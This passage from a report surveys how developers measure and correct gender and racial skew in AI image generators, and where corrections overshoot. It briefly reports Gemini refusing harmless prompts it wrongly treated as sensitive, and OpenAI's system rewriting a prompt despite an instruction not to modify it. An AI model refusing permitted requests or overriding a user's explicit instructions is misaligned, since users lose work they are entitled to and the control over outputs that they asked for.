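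For some prompts, such as "a thief", the world as it ought to be gives no ratio to aim for. A better world might have more women among its judges but not among its thieves, and a perfect world would have no thieves. The best reason to vary these pictures is that always giving the thief the same skin colour demeans the people who share it.

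## How developers correct outputs, and where correction fails

A developer who wants 34% of generated judges to be women can intervene in four main places: the training data, the prompt, the denoising steps and the finished network. The methods differ in where the target proportion enters and who sets it, and some well-known corrections have no published target.

### Balancing the training data

One of OpenAI's corrections repaired a skew the company had introduced itself. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that engineers filtered out violent and sexual images before training DALL-E 2. They then compared a test model trained on the original images with one trained on the filtered set. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first drew more men than women, while the second drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the filter removed more images of women because the original collection showed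 them in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filter itself might be biased.

The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. A small change across the whole collection can therefore accompany a large change for a particular prompt.

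To repair the skew, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. Its own illustration is a collection of equal numbers of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance. For the real collection, engineers trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and set

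weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" came within 1% of their original levels.

The target here was the makeup of the unfiltered collection, which the people who posted the pictures had unknowingly set. If 80% of the chief executives in that collection were men, the repaired data would aim for 80% too. Developers can also choose weights to meet other targets, such as parity. If women appear in 15% of the photographs of engineers, a developer can reach parity by counting each picture of a woman about 5.7 times as heavily as each picture of a man. OpenAI did not attempt this, and called fixing the biases of the original data a difficult problem beyond the scope of its work. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports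 that the company loosened its broadest filters for the next version, and that this reduced the bias against pictures of women.

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) object in *Fair Diffusion* that changing the training data would require a separate dataset and trained model for every definition of fairness. Balanced data also may not give balanced output. They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of about 150 occupations with photographs from LAION. The output was more skewed than the photographs in 56% of the occupations, about equally skewed in 22% and less skewed in 22%. Some of the extra skew probably comes from the mismatch between captions and prompts that Seshadri and colleagues found. Reweighting the data by gender alone would not remove that mismatch.

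### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can also change the prompt instead of the model. If a prompt mentions a person without giving a gender or ethnicity, a program adds them before sending the prompt to the image generator.

OpenAI may have done this in July 2022, when it changed how DALL-E 2 handled prompts such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says only that the technique works "at the system level" when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender. The stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. That target is based on the world's population rather than on the people who work in each occupation. Since about half of all people are women, it amounts to gender parity in every occupation.

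The company reported that users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. It gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The result also doesn't show whether the pictures matched the world's population.

OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT rewrites vague requests into detailed prompts before passing them to DALL-E 3. In an early trial, the people pictured were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions so that it described a wider range of people. The company warned that rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce biases of its own and go against what the user wants. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human traits to things that were not human. OpenAI also conceded that the resulting mix of people might not match the make-up of any particular culture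 or region.

Tuning the instructions raised OpenAI's internal score for following its guidelines from 60.8 to 64.0. Having another language model revise the prompt again raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI launched the 64.0 version, citing speed, performance and user experience. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) gave OpenAI's API the prompt "A Doctor". The system expanded it into a paragraph about a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic, with a white coat, a stethoscope and a look of "gentle concern and genuine compassion". When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system rewrote it anyway, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his 40s with "a glint of determination in his eyes". Two examples cannot establish a pattern, but they show how rewriting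 can vary a doctor's gender while adding stereotypical details.

This process does not require the developer to specify what share of the doctors should be women. The language model picks "woman" or "man" with probabilities that depend on its training and instructions, and it normally has no record of the doctors it has described to other users. If the instructions ask only for variety and the model picks "woman" 78% of the time, 78% of the doctors will be women. A developer could instead have an ordinary program draw the gender at random from a fixed distribution, which would make the target explicit. OpenAI says it measured the genders and races its system added, but the system card does not include the distribution.

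The user's location can affect the result too. Hammad and Sowah used WhatsApp to ask Meta's image generator, Emu, for pictures of a politician. With a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag, and with a Ghanaian number the flags were Ghanaian. Using the phone number determines which country "a politician" refers to, but it may pick the wrong one if the user is writing about somewhere else.

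### Steering during generation

Fair Diffusion, the method that Friedrich and colleagues propose, leaves both the user's prompt and the trained network unchanged. It works during denoising, by extending the guidance that makes a picture follow its prompt:

1. A lookup table lists the prompts that need correction, such as those containing "firefighter", and the traits to vary.
2. When a prompt matches an entry, the program makes a random draw with the probability given for that entry.
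3. Depending on the draw, it pushes the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse, as the noise is removed.

The target is the probability in the second step, which Friedrich and colleagues set to 50% when they tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They grouped the occupations by whether they leaned male or female, and in both groups the median share of women came within four percentage points of parity. Starting from the same noise kept most of each picture's composition intact. The share of women still varied between individual occupations, and the prompt "a photo of the face of a dishwasher" caused problems because the training pictures mostly showed the machine.

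Whoever fills in the table can choose a different proportion. Friedrich and colleagues give 70/30 or the occupational statistics of the user's country as options, and they note that an advertiser might want to over-represent a group for a time. They decline to argue for any particular proportion, and they acknowledge that a malicious user could use the same control to worsen a skew.

The lookup table misses any occupation that nobody thought to list. Smith and colleagues point out that steering is also slow, because it adds calculations at each denoising step.

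### Fine-tuning towards a distribution

Fine-tuning builds the correction into the network, so it needs no table or extra step when a user sends a prompt. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, had Stable Diffusion generate batches of pictures for 1,000 occupations and used a classifier to estimate each person's gender, race or age. The program then calculated which pictures would have to change for the batch to match a chosen distribution.

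Suppose that a batch of ten doctors has eight men and two women, and the target is parity. Three of the men need to become women. The program selects the three whose classifier scores would have to change least, which are usually those who already look least clearly male. (The actual calculation averages over random batches from the target distribution, so it does not insist on exactly five of each.) Training then adjusts the network to reduce

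total error = mismatch with the target + λ₁ · unwanted change to the picture + λ₂ · loss of facial realism

where λ₁ and λ₂ fix how much the second and third terms count. Without those terms, the network could reach the right proportions by producing poor or irrelevant pictures.

Shen and colleagues tested the result on 50 other occupations. Their gender bias score is the gap between the shares of men and women, averaged across occupations. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.23, equivalent to a change from about 84/16 to 62/38. With 60 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 by chance. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that anyone can do the job regardless of gender reduced the score only to 0.56. One rival method, which tries to remove gender from the encoded prompt, raised it to 0.98.

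Correcting one trait can disturb another. When Shen and colleagues balanced only race, the gender score rose to 0.74. When they balanced gender and race together, the share of people aged about 40 or over fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. They then added an age target of 25% and reached an average of 24.8%, though individual occupations varied. They applied the same target to every occupation, including senators, whom the original model had always drawn as old. Since nearly all American senators are over 40, reaching this target would make those pictures less accurate.

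The network can also learn to get the right label from the classifier without drawing what the label describes. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the part of the network that draws the picture, it produced some people whom the classifier labeled as one gender but human viewers saw as the other. The researchers recommend adjusting the part that interprets the prompt instead.

| Method | Where the target enters | Who set it in the example |
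|---|---|---|
| Reweighting data | The weight of each training picture | OpenAI, which aimed to match its unfiltered data |
| Rewriting prompts | The rewriter's instructions and learned probabilities | OpenAI, without publishing a proportion |
| Steering | A probability in a lookup table | Friedrich and colleagues, who chose 50% |
| Fine-tuning | The distribution used in training | Shen and colleagues, who chose equal shares for gender and race and 25% for older people |

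Later methods keep the target adjustable. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) works on the outputs of closed models and aims to make a batch match any distribution the user specifies. *FairGen* (2025), another steering method, treats which distribution is fair as out of scope. Smith and colleagues found in their survey that researchers rarely defend the targets they use. Developers who can reach any target still need a reason for choosing one, and a model can produce a 50/50 split between two groups while serving one of them worse in other ways.

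### When the correction overshoots

Hammad and Sowah's main experiment shows that a correction without a published target can replace a skew toward men with one toward women. They generated 50 pictures for each of 30 professions with DALL-E 3, Emu, SDXL and Stable Cascade, another model from the makers of Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 3 showed more women than men in 28 of the 30 professions. SDXL and Stable Cascade drew only male doctors, and 88% of Emu's doctors were men, while 82% of DALL-E 3's were women.

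| Prompt | Women in DALL-E 3's pictures (%) | Real share cited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 73 | 5.8 |
| Astronaut | 83 | 16.9 |
| AI researcher | 65 | 26 |
| Scientist | 76 | 30 |

Women made up 73% of the pilots DALL-E 3 drew, which is 67 percentage points above the real share of 5.8% and 23 points above parity. A model that drew only men would be much closer to the real share, 5.8 points below it, but 50 points short of parity. DALL-E 3 therefore overcorrected whether the target was the real share or parity. Its result would be a success only if OpenAI had aimed to over-represent women, and OpenAI did not say that it had.

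Exactly 50 pictures with one labelled person in each cannot produce 73%, so Hammad and Sowah must have left some pictures out or counted in another way. The discrepancy hardly matters when the gap is 67 points.

Hammad and Sowah attribute the surplus of women to the rewriting, but they could not test this by switching it off. OpenAI's early trial had already produced mostly women, but the Finnish comparison in *The Digital Mirror* found that DALL-E 3 drew mostly men. Hammad and Sowah also cite an Australian study in which women were only 29.7% of the pharmacists and medical students that DALL-E 3 drew. They suspect that OpenAI changed the system between the Australian study and their own. A company can revise its rewriting instructions at any time without changing the model's name, so an audit of DALL-E 3 may be accurate only for the months in which it was done.

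Users who write their own diversity instructions get equally erratic results. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared plain prompts with prompts that explicitly asked for diversity. Each figure below comes from ten pictures or slightly fewer.

| Occupation and model | Women, plain prompt (%) | Women, diversity prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CEO, Grok-2 | 0 | 100 |
| CEO, DALL-E 3 | 70 | 100 |
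| CEO, FLUX.1-dev | 56 | 33 |
| Software engineer, Imagen 4 | 0 | 90 |
| Nurse, Imagen 4 | 100 | 40 |
| Nurse, SDXL Turbo | 100 | 100 |

Even when all ten people depicted are women, the long-run share of women could be as low as 69%, so the exact figures mean little. But the change from no women to all women among the chief executives Grok-2 depicted is far too large to be due to chance. The nurses depicted by SDXL Turbo remained female but changed from all white to all Black.

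In both cases, one type of person replaced another as the most common output, probably because a generator prompted for a diverse picture of one person can only draw someone other than its usual type. If it does this for every request, the exception becomes the new usual type. Fair Diffusion avoids this problem by randomly shifting some pictures one way and some the other. The reversals in written personas, such as Gemini's mostly female engineers, may have a similar cause.

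### Gemini in February 2024

A correction can also go wrong by applying to prompts that don't need it. In early February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began creating pictures of people using the Imagen 2 image model. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), users complained about pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about apparent refusals to show white people. Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

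In Google's own account, published on 23 February, Raghavan called some of the pictures "inaccurate or even offensive" but did not describe the soldiers or the Vikings. He gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

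Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, including ordinary football players and dog walkers, and promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it. The feature was still off when Hammad and Sowah ran their tests, so they had to leave Gemini out.

Raghavan did not say what range Google had aimed for, or whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model or both. Aiming for different proportions would only have made false pictures of the soldiers rarer. To prevent them, Google needed a rule for recognising when a prompt referred to a group whose make-up was already known.

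The refusals were a separate failure, since refusing a prompt for "a white veterinarian" makes the output neither more varied nor more accurate.

### The price in historical accuracy

Google's explanation raised the question of how much a diversity instruction reduces accuracy when it applies to every prompt. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built a test, DoFaiR, to measure this. It covers 756 groups of participants in historical events, 600 for race and 156 for gender. GPT-4o proposed the events and groups, a program retrieved relevant passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o used them to label which races or genders took part and which was the most common. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

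The researchers asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion for pictures showing the faces of each group. They then repeated the requests with one of two diversity instructions. One was that the people should be "from diverse racial groups", or from diverse gender groups in the half of the test that covered gender. The other was that anyone could hold the role regardless of skin colour, race or gender.

The main measure is the percentage of seven racial categories whose presence or absence in the picture matches the record. If the record shows only white people and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, the two match on five of the seven categories, so the picture scores 71%. A second measure counts the surplus racial groups in the picture, converted here from a percentage of the seven categories.

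| DALL-E 3, race | Categories correct (%) | Average surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64.90 | 1.3 |
| First diversity instruction | 56.63 | 2.0 |
| First instruction with retrieved facts | 68.55 | 1.0 |
| Second diversity instruction | 56.39 | 2.2 |
| Second instruction with retrieved facts | 69.46 | 1.0 |

The diversity instructions lowered accuracy by about 8.4 percentage points, or a little over half a category per picture. On the racial half of the test, 54.7% of the cases became more diverse, and 63.8% of those also became less accurate. The gender results are less reliable because the published table has identical figures for a Stable Diffusion test and a DALL-E 3 test, which looks like a copying error.

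Even without an added instruction, DALL-E 3 was wrong about more than a third of the categories. OpenAI's automatic prompt rewriting may have contributed, since Hammad and Sowah found that it applied to every prompt they sent through the same interface. If so, the first row of the table already includes a diversity intervention. But Stable Diffusion, which doesn't rewrite prompts, scored only 63.70%.

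Labelling errors probably account for some of the surplus groups. The researchers identified race with FairFace, a face classifier. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared FairFace's labels with human labels on 100 generated pictures and found that FairFace got the race wrong for about 20% of the faces. At that rate, a picture of ten people of the same race would have an 89% chance of appearing to include another race. In the same comparison, DeepFace, which produced the disputed figures for nurses, got the gender wrong for about 21% of the faces, compared with 2% for FairFace. The paper calls these figures "accuracy", but its conclusion makes sense only if they are error rates.

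Such errors lower every score in the table, including those with retrieved facts, so they do not explain the drop. But they suggest that even a perfectly accurate set of pictures would score well below 100%.

Wan and colleagues had a language model read the retrieved Wikipedia passages and write the relevant facts into the image prompt. This more than recovered the lost accuracy under both instructions. Telling the language model to "think step by step" without supplying facts worked less well on the main measure. Its reasoning sometimes included the correct fact that only men had taken part in an event, followed by a plan to include women because the instruction called for diversity.

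The test that showed a recovery to about 69% favors the correction method, because the researchers retrieved facts for the corrected prompts from the same source, and in the same way, as the passages GPT-4o used to label the right answers. The human check suggests that those labels are mostly right, but a system would do worse on events that Wikipedia covers badly. The test also applies the diversity instruction to every historical group as a stress test, so it does not measure what a developer would lose by applying the instruction only to prompts such as "a doctor".

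### A trade-off between two scores

Huang and colleagues tried to separate requests that call for facts from those that call for even treatment. They collected 19 American statistics, including employment, crime and life expectancy, and wrote two kinds of query about each. An objective query asks which group has the highest or lowest rate, and has a correct answer. A subjective query describes a situation involving individuals, such as a supermarket guard who must decide which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent theft. Group statistics do not identify the thief, so the researchers want the answers spread evenly across groups.

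They then proved that accuracy and evenness conflict. Suppose that a query has *k* possible answers, one of which is correct, and that a model gives the correct answer in a share *a* of its attempts. Its answers are as even as possible if the remaining attempts are divided equally among the wrong options. The greatest possible evenness is then

E_max = [−a · log a − (1 − a) · log((1 − a) / (k − 1))] / log k

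This is the Shannon entropy of the answers, scaled so that an even spread scores 1.

| Share of correct answers | Maximum evenness, two options | Maximum evenness, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The proof assumes that the query has exactly one correct answer and that both scores come from the same set of answers. The result then follows almost by definition, since a model that always gives the correct answer cannot also give every answer equally often. The proof covers a single query, but the bound also holds for averages over queries with the same number of options, because the curve bends downwards throughout.

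When accuracy is measured on objective queries and evenness on subjective ones, the theorem does not limit their combination, so a model could score perfectly on both. GPT-4o came close for gender, with 95.56% accuracy on objective queries and a fairness score of 98.39% on subjective ones. If both scores had come from the same answers, that accuracy would have capped evenness at about 26%, whereas GPT-4o's evenness in the basic subjective scenarios was 97%.

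The fairness score itself is more lenient than evenness. Huang and colleagues combine evenness, E, with a measure of how similar a model's answers are when the question changes from "highest" to "lowest", K:

fairness = E + K − E · K

A model that answers "male" to every question has an evenness of 0 but a similarity of 1, so its fairness score is a perfect 1. The researchers accept this because, they argue, such a model treats no group differently across questions. By the same reasoning, a generator that drew a man for every occupation would count as fair, even though its male default could not be more extreme.

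For image generators, the trade-off was not the main obstacle even on objective queries. Midjourney picked the correct gender 48.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and its evenness was only 64%. Under the theorem, its evenness could have been nearly 100% without any loss of accuracy.

The theorem also does not describe the dispute about "a doctor", because that prompt has no single correct answer. No general law makes accuracy and diversity exclude each other here, and how far a proportional target conflicts with parity depends on the occupation's base rate. If 60% of doctors are men, the proportional target is a 60/40 split, which has an evenness of 0.97, close to parity's 1. For an occupation that is 95% male, the proportional target has an evenness of only 0.29, so the conflict with parity is large.

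A system that adds facts to prompts has to tell the two kinds of query apart, and this is harder than the theorem makes it look. Retrieved facts improved DALL-E 3's pictures of historical groups, but the same kind of information pushed GPT-4o towards judging individuals by their group. When Huang and colleagues put the relevant statistics before a subjective query about who was most likely to fit a description, GPT-4o chose the gender with the highest rate 66% of the time, compared with 50% if it had chosen evenly. For race, it chose the group with the highest rate 50% of the time, compared with 25%. Gemini's tuning failed at a similar task when it varied the people shown as German soldiers of the Second World War, as it would for a request to show people walking their dogs.

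## Compromise rules tested on hard cases

Several researchers and developers have proposed compromises between always matching base rates and always showing equal numbers. Most of these proposals amount to one of four rules.

Under a no-exaggeration rule, developers remove a model's amplification of existing biases but leave the biases themselves. Kirk and colleagues leaned this way in their study of GPT-2. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) found bias against women and African Americans in three image generators, and they ask that such systems at least not amplify existing biases. The no-exaggeration rule lets developers go no further than that minimum.

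Under a facts-or-variety rule, the model follows the factual record when a request concerns a specific group and varies people freely otherwise. Raghavan stated this policy for Google after Gemini's failure, and Huang and colleagues based their test on it.

A user's-choice rule lets the person making the request set the proportions. Friedrich and colleagues designed their steering method to allow this, and *Who Defines Fairness?* develops the idea furthest.

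Under a disclose-or-ask rule, the developer either tells users which default it picked or has the model ask before it draws. Richter and colleagues want designers to disclose when they depart from what users expect. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that asks users questions.

### Letting the user pick the distribution

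The method in *Who Defines Fairness?* is called target-based prompting. It works in four steps:

1. The user picks a target, such as equal shares, the proportions in a particular country, or figures of their own.
2. A language model identifies the subject of the prompt and looks up the share of each group, with sources and a score for its own confidence.
3. The system splits the order into matching prompts, such as "a doctor who is Asian", in the chosen proportions.
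4. An ordinary image generator draws each one, and the system keeps a record of the target so that anyone can compare it with the result.

For "doctor", the language model returned 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. An order of 50 pictures would become 27 prompts for white doctors, 10 for Asian doctors, 3 for Black doctors and 10 for others. Filling quotas this way keeps a small batch from being unrepresentative by chance. But someone who ordered one picture at a time would get only white doctors, because 0.552 rounds to one and the other shares round to zero, unless the system chose each doctor's group at random according to these shares.

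The tests covered 30 occupations and six other descriptions. Before any correction, a photorealistic version of Stable Diffusion depicted under 2% of people in high-prestige jobs with the two darkest of six skin types, compared with over 48% in low-prestige jobs. With an equal target, the figure for high-prestige jobs rose to 30%. Across four generators, the average distance from an even split between light, medium and dark skin fell by between 69% and 91%.

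Two rival methods overshot badly. One, EntiGen, gave dark skin to 93% of people in low-prestige jobs. The researchers think this happens because captions rarely mention light skin, so asking for dark skin has a strong effect while asking for light skin has almost none. Their own quotas control the prompts, but a generator can still fail to depict something the prompt specifies, so they go too far in saying that the quotas meet the target whatever the generator's biases.

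For occupations, the researchers also never tested the proportional target, which would use the real shares alone. They tried equal shares, a blend halfway between equal and real shares, and a deliberately lopsided target. They also set targets by race and measured skin tone, so the results cannot show whether 55.2% of the doctors would have looked white.

### A choice with a minimum

In *Generative Discrimination*, Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2024) examine the problem under European Union law. They distinguish demeaning content, which can appear in a single picture, from inadequate representation, which appears only across many outputs. EU non-discrimination law is poorly suited to inadequate representation because a claimant must normally show a "particular disadvantage", such as being refused a loan, and a long series of pictures of male CEOs does not cause anyone a disadvantage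 of that kind.

They would extend the law to intangible harms, borrowing the reasoning of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court held that segregated schools harmed Black children even when the buildings and teachers were equal. But they don't want the law to dictate each picture. They think it impractical to represent every group equally in every context, and they think general law is largely unsuitable for requiring inclusive content, partly because of free speech.

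They offer a "corridor of permissible output" as one alternative. The law would require AI providers to let deployers choose how inclusive the output should be, above a guaranteed minimum. A deployer is whoever puts the model to use, such as a publisher or a maker of school software, so the person typing the prompt might not get to choose.

The chapter does not specify how high the minimum should be, and the rule's effect depends almost entirely on that. A minimum set at the base rate would forbid exaggerating real disparities and leave the rest to choice, while one set at equal numbers would settle the dispute in favour of parity. Hacker and colleagues prefer output that represents a more equitable society, with allowance for differences between countries.

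### Asking before drawing

The prototype by Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind turns a prompt into a list of things the picture might contain, each with a probability and a score for importance. Users can edit the list, and the system asks them about details that are both important and uncertain, such as the cuisine when someone requests a breakfast. In a user study, more than 90% of participants expected such questions to help, and participants preferred the resulting pictures to those from an ordinary generator in over 80% of comparisons.

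A drawback of this way of choosing questions is that the system is less likely to ask about stronger stereotypes. If the language model gives a 99% probability that a mechanic is a man, gender carries only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so the system has little reason to ask about it. An attentive user could still notice the 99% in the list and change it.

Answering questions also takes effort. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people tried to reproduce photographs by describing them to an assistant, with a bonus for good results. The assistant could ask up to 15 questions per picture, and people answered a median of three. An assistant trained to ask better questions got closer to the photograph with an average of 2.8 answers than the untrained one did with 4.9. In simulations, however, trained assistants that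 could decide when to stop asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details.

Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the expected benefit of the best result with the answer, minus the expected benefit of the best result without it. Suppose getting the gender right is worth 1 to each user. If users split evenly between wanting a man and wanting a woman, asking adds 0.5 on average. If 90% want a man, always drawing a man already satisfies them, so asking adds only 0.1. The calculation includes only benefits to the user, not to the pupils who will see the picture.

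### Six requests

The table shows what each rule implies for six requests, assuming that 60% of doctors are men and that the CEOs are American.

| Request | No exaggeration | Facts or variety | User's choice | Disclose or ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor for a slide | A man 60% of the time | A man or a woman, at odds the rule leaves open | The user's odds, or the default | The default with a notice, or a question |
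| Ten CEOs | About 1 woman (Fortune 500) or 3 (all companies) | A mix, with no fixed number | Any number from 0 to 10 | The default mix with a notice, or a question about which companies |
| German soldiers in 1943 | Men, nearly all white | Men, nearly all white | Depends on the setting | Depends on the default |
| Ten prison inmates | Mostly men, with the racial mix of a country's prisons | Unclear which half of the rule applies | Depends on the setting | The default with its source, or a question about race |
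| Children's book with six jobs | Usually the majority gender in each job | A free mix | The writer's mix | A question to the writer |
| 1,000 invented customers | The real mix, if anyone knows it | A free mix | The company's own figures | A question about which customers |

The slide is a weak test of the rules, because any of them could produce the same picture of a woman. They give different results mainly when someone needs a set of people or when a record exists.

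The no-exaggeration and facts-or-variety rules agree about the German soldiers. A picture with too much variety exaggerates nothing, so the no-exaggeration rule excludes soldiers like Gemini's only because of its instruction to go no further. The US Army of 1943 would be a harder case. It had Black soldiers but kept most of them in separate units, so a picture of a mixed squad could match the army's overall proportions and still misrepresent how Black soldiers served.

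The "user's choice" rule gives the same result as the "no exaggeration" rule for the invented customers if the company enters accurate figures. For the children's book, it gives the same result as the "facts-or-variety" rule if the writer asks for a mix.

### Results that supporters would reject

A children's book might show a pilot, an engineer, a chef, a social worker, a primary teacher and a housekeeper. American women hold about 6%, 15%, 23%, 82%, 74% and 89% of these jobs, respectively. If a generator followed these base rates perfectly, a third of such books would show every worker as the majority gender for their job, and the average book would have only one exception. With equal odds, one book in 64 would be entirely conventional. People who support the no-exaggeration rule because they dislike stereotypes probably wouldn't consider the base-rate result a success. Zhou and colleagues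 found that generators made women look younger than men and smile more. The compromise rules don't address these differences if they govern only the shares of men and women.

Inmates pose a different problem because prison records reflect the effects of policing and sentencing. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, argue that accurate depictions can help maintain harmful hierarchies, and that it is often unclear who has the authority to say what represents a group. They would ask instead whether a depiction diminishes people's ability to participate in society as equals. This test explains what could be wrong with a demographically accurate set of depictions of inmates, but it doesn't specify what proportions a model should use instead.

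The facts-or-variety rule does no better here. "Ten prison inmates" is a generic phrase, so the rule allows free variation, which could make half of the inmates women, far above the real share. The rule also fails the product researchers, who need the proportions of a real population but whose request looks generic because their customers are invented. Supporters who adopted the rule to protect accuracy would lose that accuracy where someone is most likely to rely on the figures.

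For "a person with a criminal record", *Who Defines Fairness?* sets statistics aside and gives each of six skin types an equal share unless the user overrides it. The researchers argue that arrest figures reflect policing. Yet the system accepts workforce figures as targets, even though they reflect barriers to employment. One could defend this difference on the grounds that workforce surveys count engineers correctly while arrest figures miscount criminals, but that defence does not cover inmates.

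The same fallback could reproduce Gemini's error. The researchers tested no historical prompts, but if the language model found no reliable figures for the German army, the system would spread the soldiers evenly across six skin types. A user who chose equal shares for every request could get a similar result.

Letting users choose the mix also lets them exclude groups. In the lopsided test, the researchers asked for 80% Black people in high-prestige jobs, and 43 of 50 pictures showed people with the darkest skin type. Someone could use the same control to get only white doctors or only Black criminals, a risk the researchers acknowledge. The minimum that Hacker and colleagues propose would limit this risk, but it would also overrule some users.

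Under the disclose-or-ask rule, a company could offer a generator that draws only male doctors, as long as it disclosed this. Few people who call for disclosure want that result. Asking users what they want avoids the problem for doctors, but many users would find the question "What race should the inmates be?" offensive, and any answer makes them choose a stereotype or a quota.

### Recognising the request

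The facts-or-variety rule works only if the system can distinguish factual requests from those that call for variety. The prompts that Huang and colleagues wrote for image generators show how similar the two can be. A request for a portrait of a person representing the highest crime rate counts as factual, while a request for a portrait of someone "most likely to engage in shoplifting" calls for an even spread.

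Image generators did poorly on the factual prompts. On race, the four models gave the right group between 22.5% and 30.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Language models did better, with GPT-4o reaching 54.6%. Placing a language model in front of the generator could therefore help, as it did when Wan and colleagues added retrieved facts. But the researchers who ran this test sorted the prompts themselves, so the scores don't measure how well a model would sort them.

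Even a good sorter would make many mistakes at scale. If 1% of a million requests to depict people concern specific historical groups, a sorter that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of request would treat 500 historical requests as generic and 49,500 generic requests as factual. The first kind of error could produce false history, while the second would mostly produce ordinary base rates instead of the variety the rule calls for, which few users would notice. A developer could therefore reasonably set the system to treat unclear requests as factual, but the more requests it treats this way, the closer the rule comes to a proportional target.

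Some requests can't be sorted by their wording alone. A children's author and a product team may both type "a nurse in her or his workplace", though the author wants a role model and the team wants a random draw. The system would have to learn the purpose from earlier conversation, from the product it is part of, or by asking. A deployer often already knows it. A company that sells market research software, for example, can set real proportions for all its customers, which is a practical advantage of leaving the choice to deployers, as Hacker and colleagues do.

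### Who sets the default

Giving users control settles little if few of them use it. If people will answer only about three questions with a bonus at stake, they seem unlikely to fill in a table of proportions for a slide. *Who Defines Fairness?* does not study how people choose targets and leaves that to future work. Smith and colleagues object more generally that corrections made through prompts shift the burden of fairness to the user.

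Suppose 5% of requests for images of American judges come from users who have chosen equal numbers of men and women, and the rest follow the default. If the default is Stable Diffusion's 3% women, 5.4% of the judges people see will be women. If the default matches the actual share, 34%, the figure will be 34.8%. Changing the default moves the total by 29 points, while the users' choices move it by less than three.

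A developer could remove the default by refusing to draw anyone until the user has chosen how to set gender, race and age. If that choice carried over to every later request, an equal split picked for doctors would also apply to soldiers and inmates. If the user had to choose each time, these attributes would use up the three questions that people typically answered, leaving none for the rest of the picture. A user who wants any doctor for a slide can truthfully answer "I don't mind", and the developer would then still have to set the odds.
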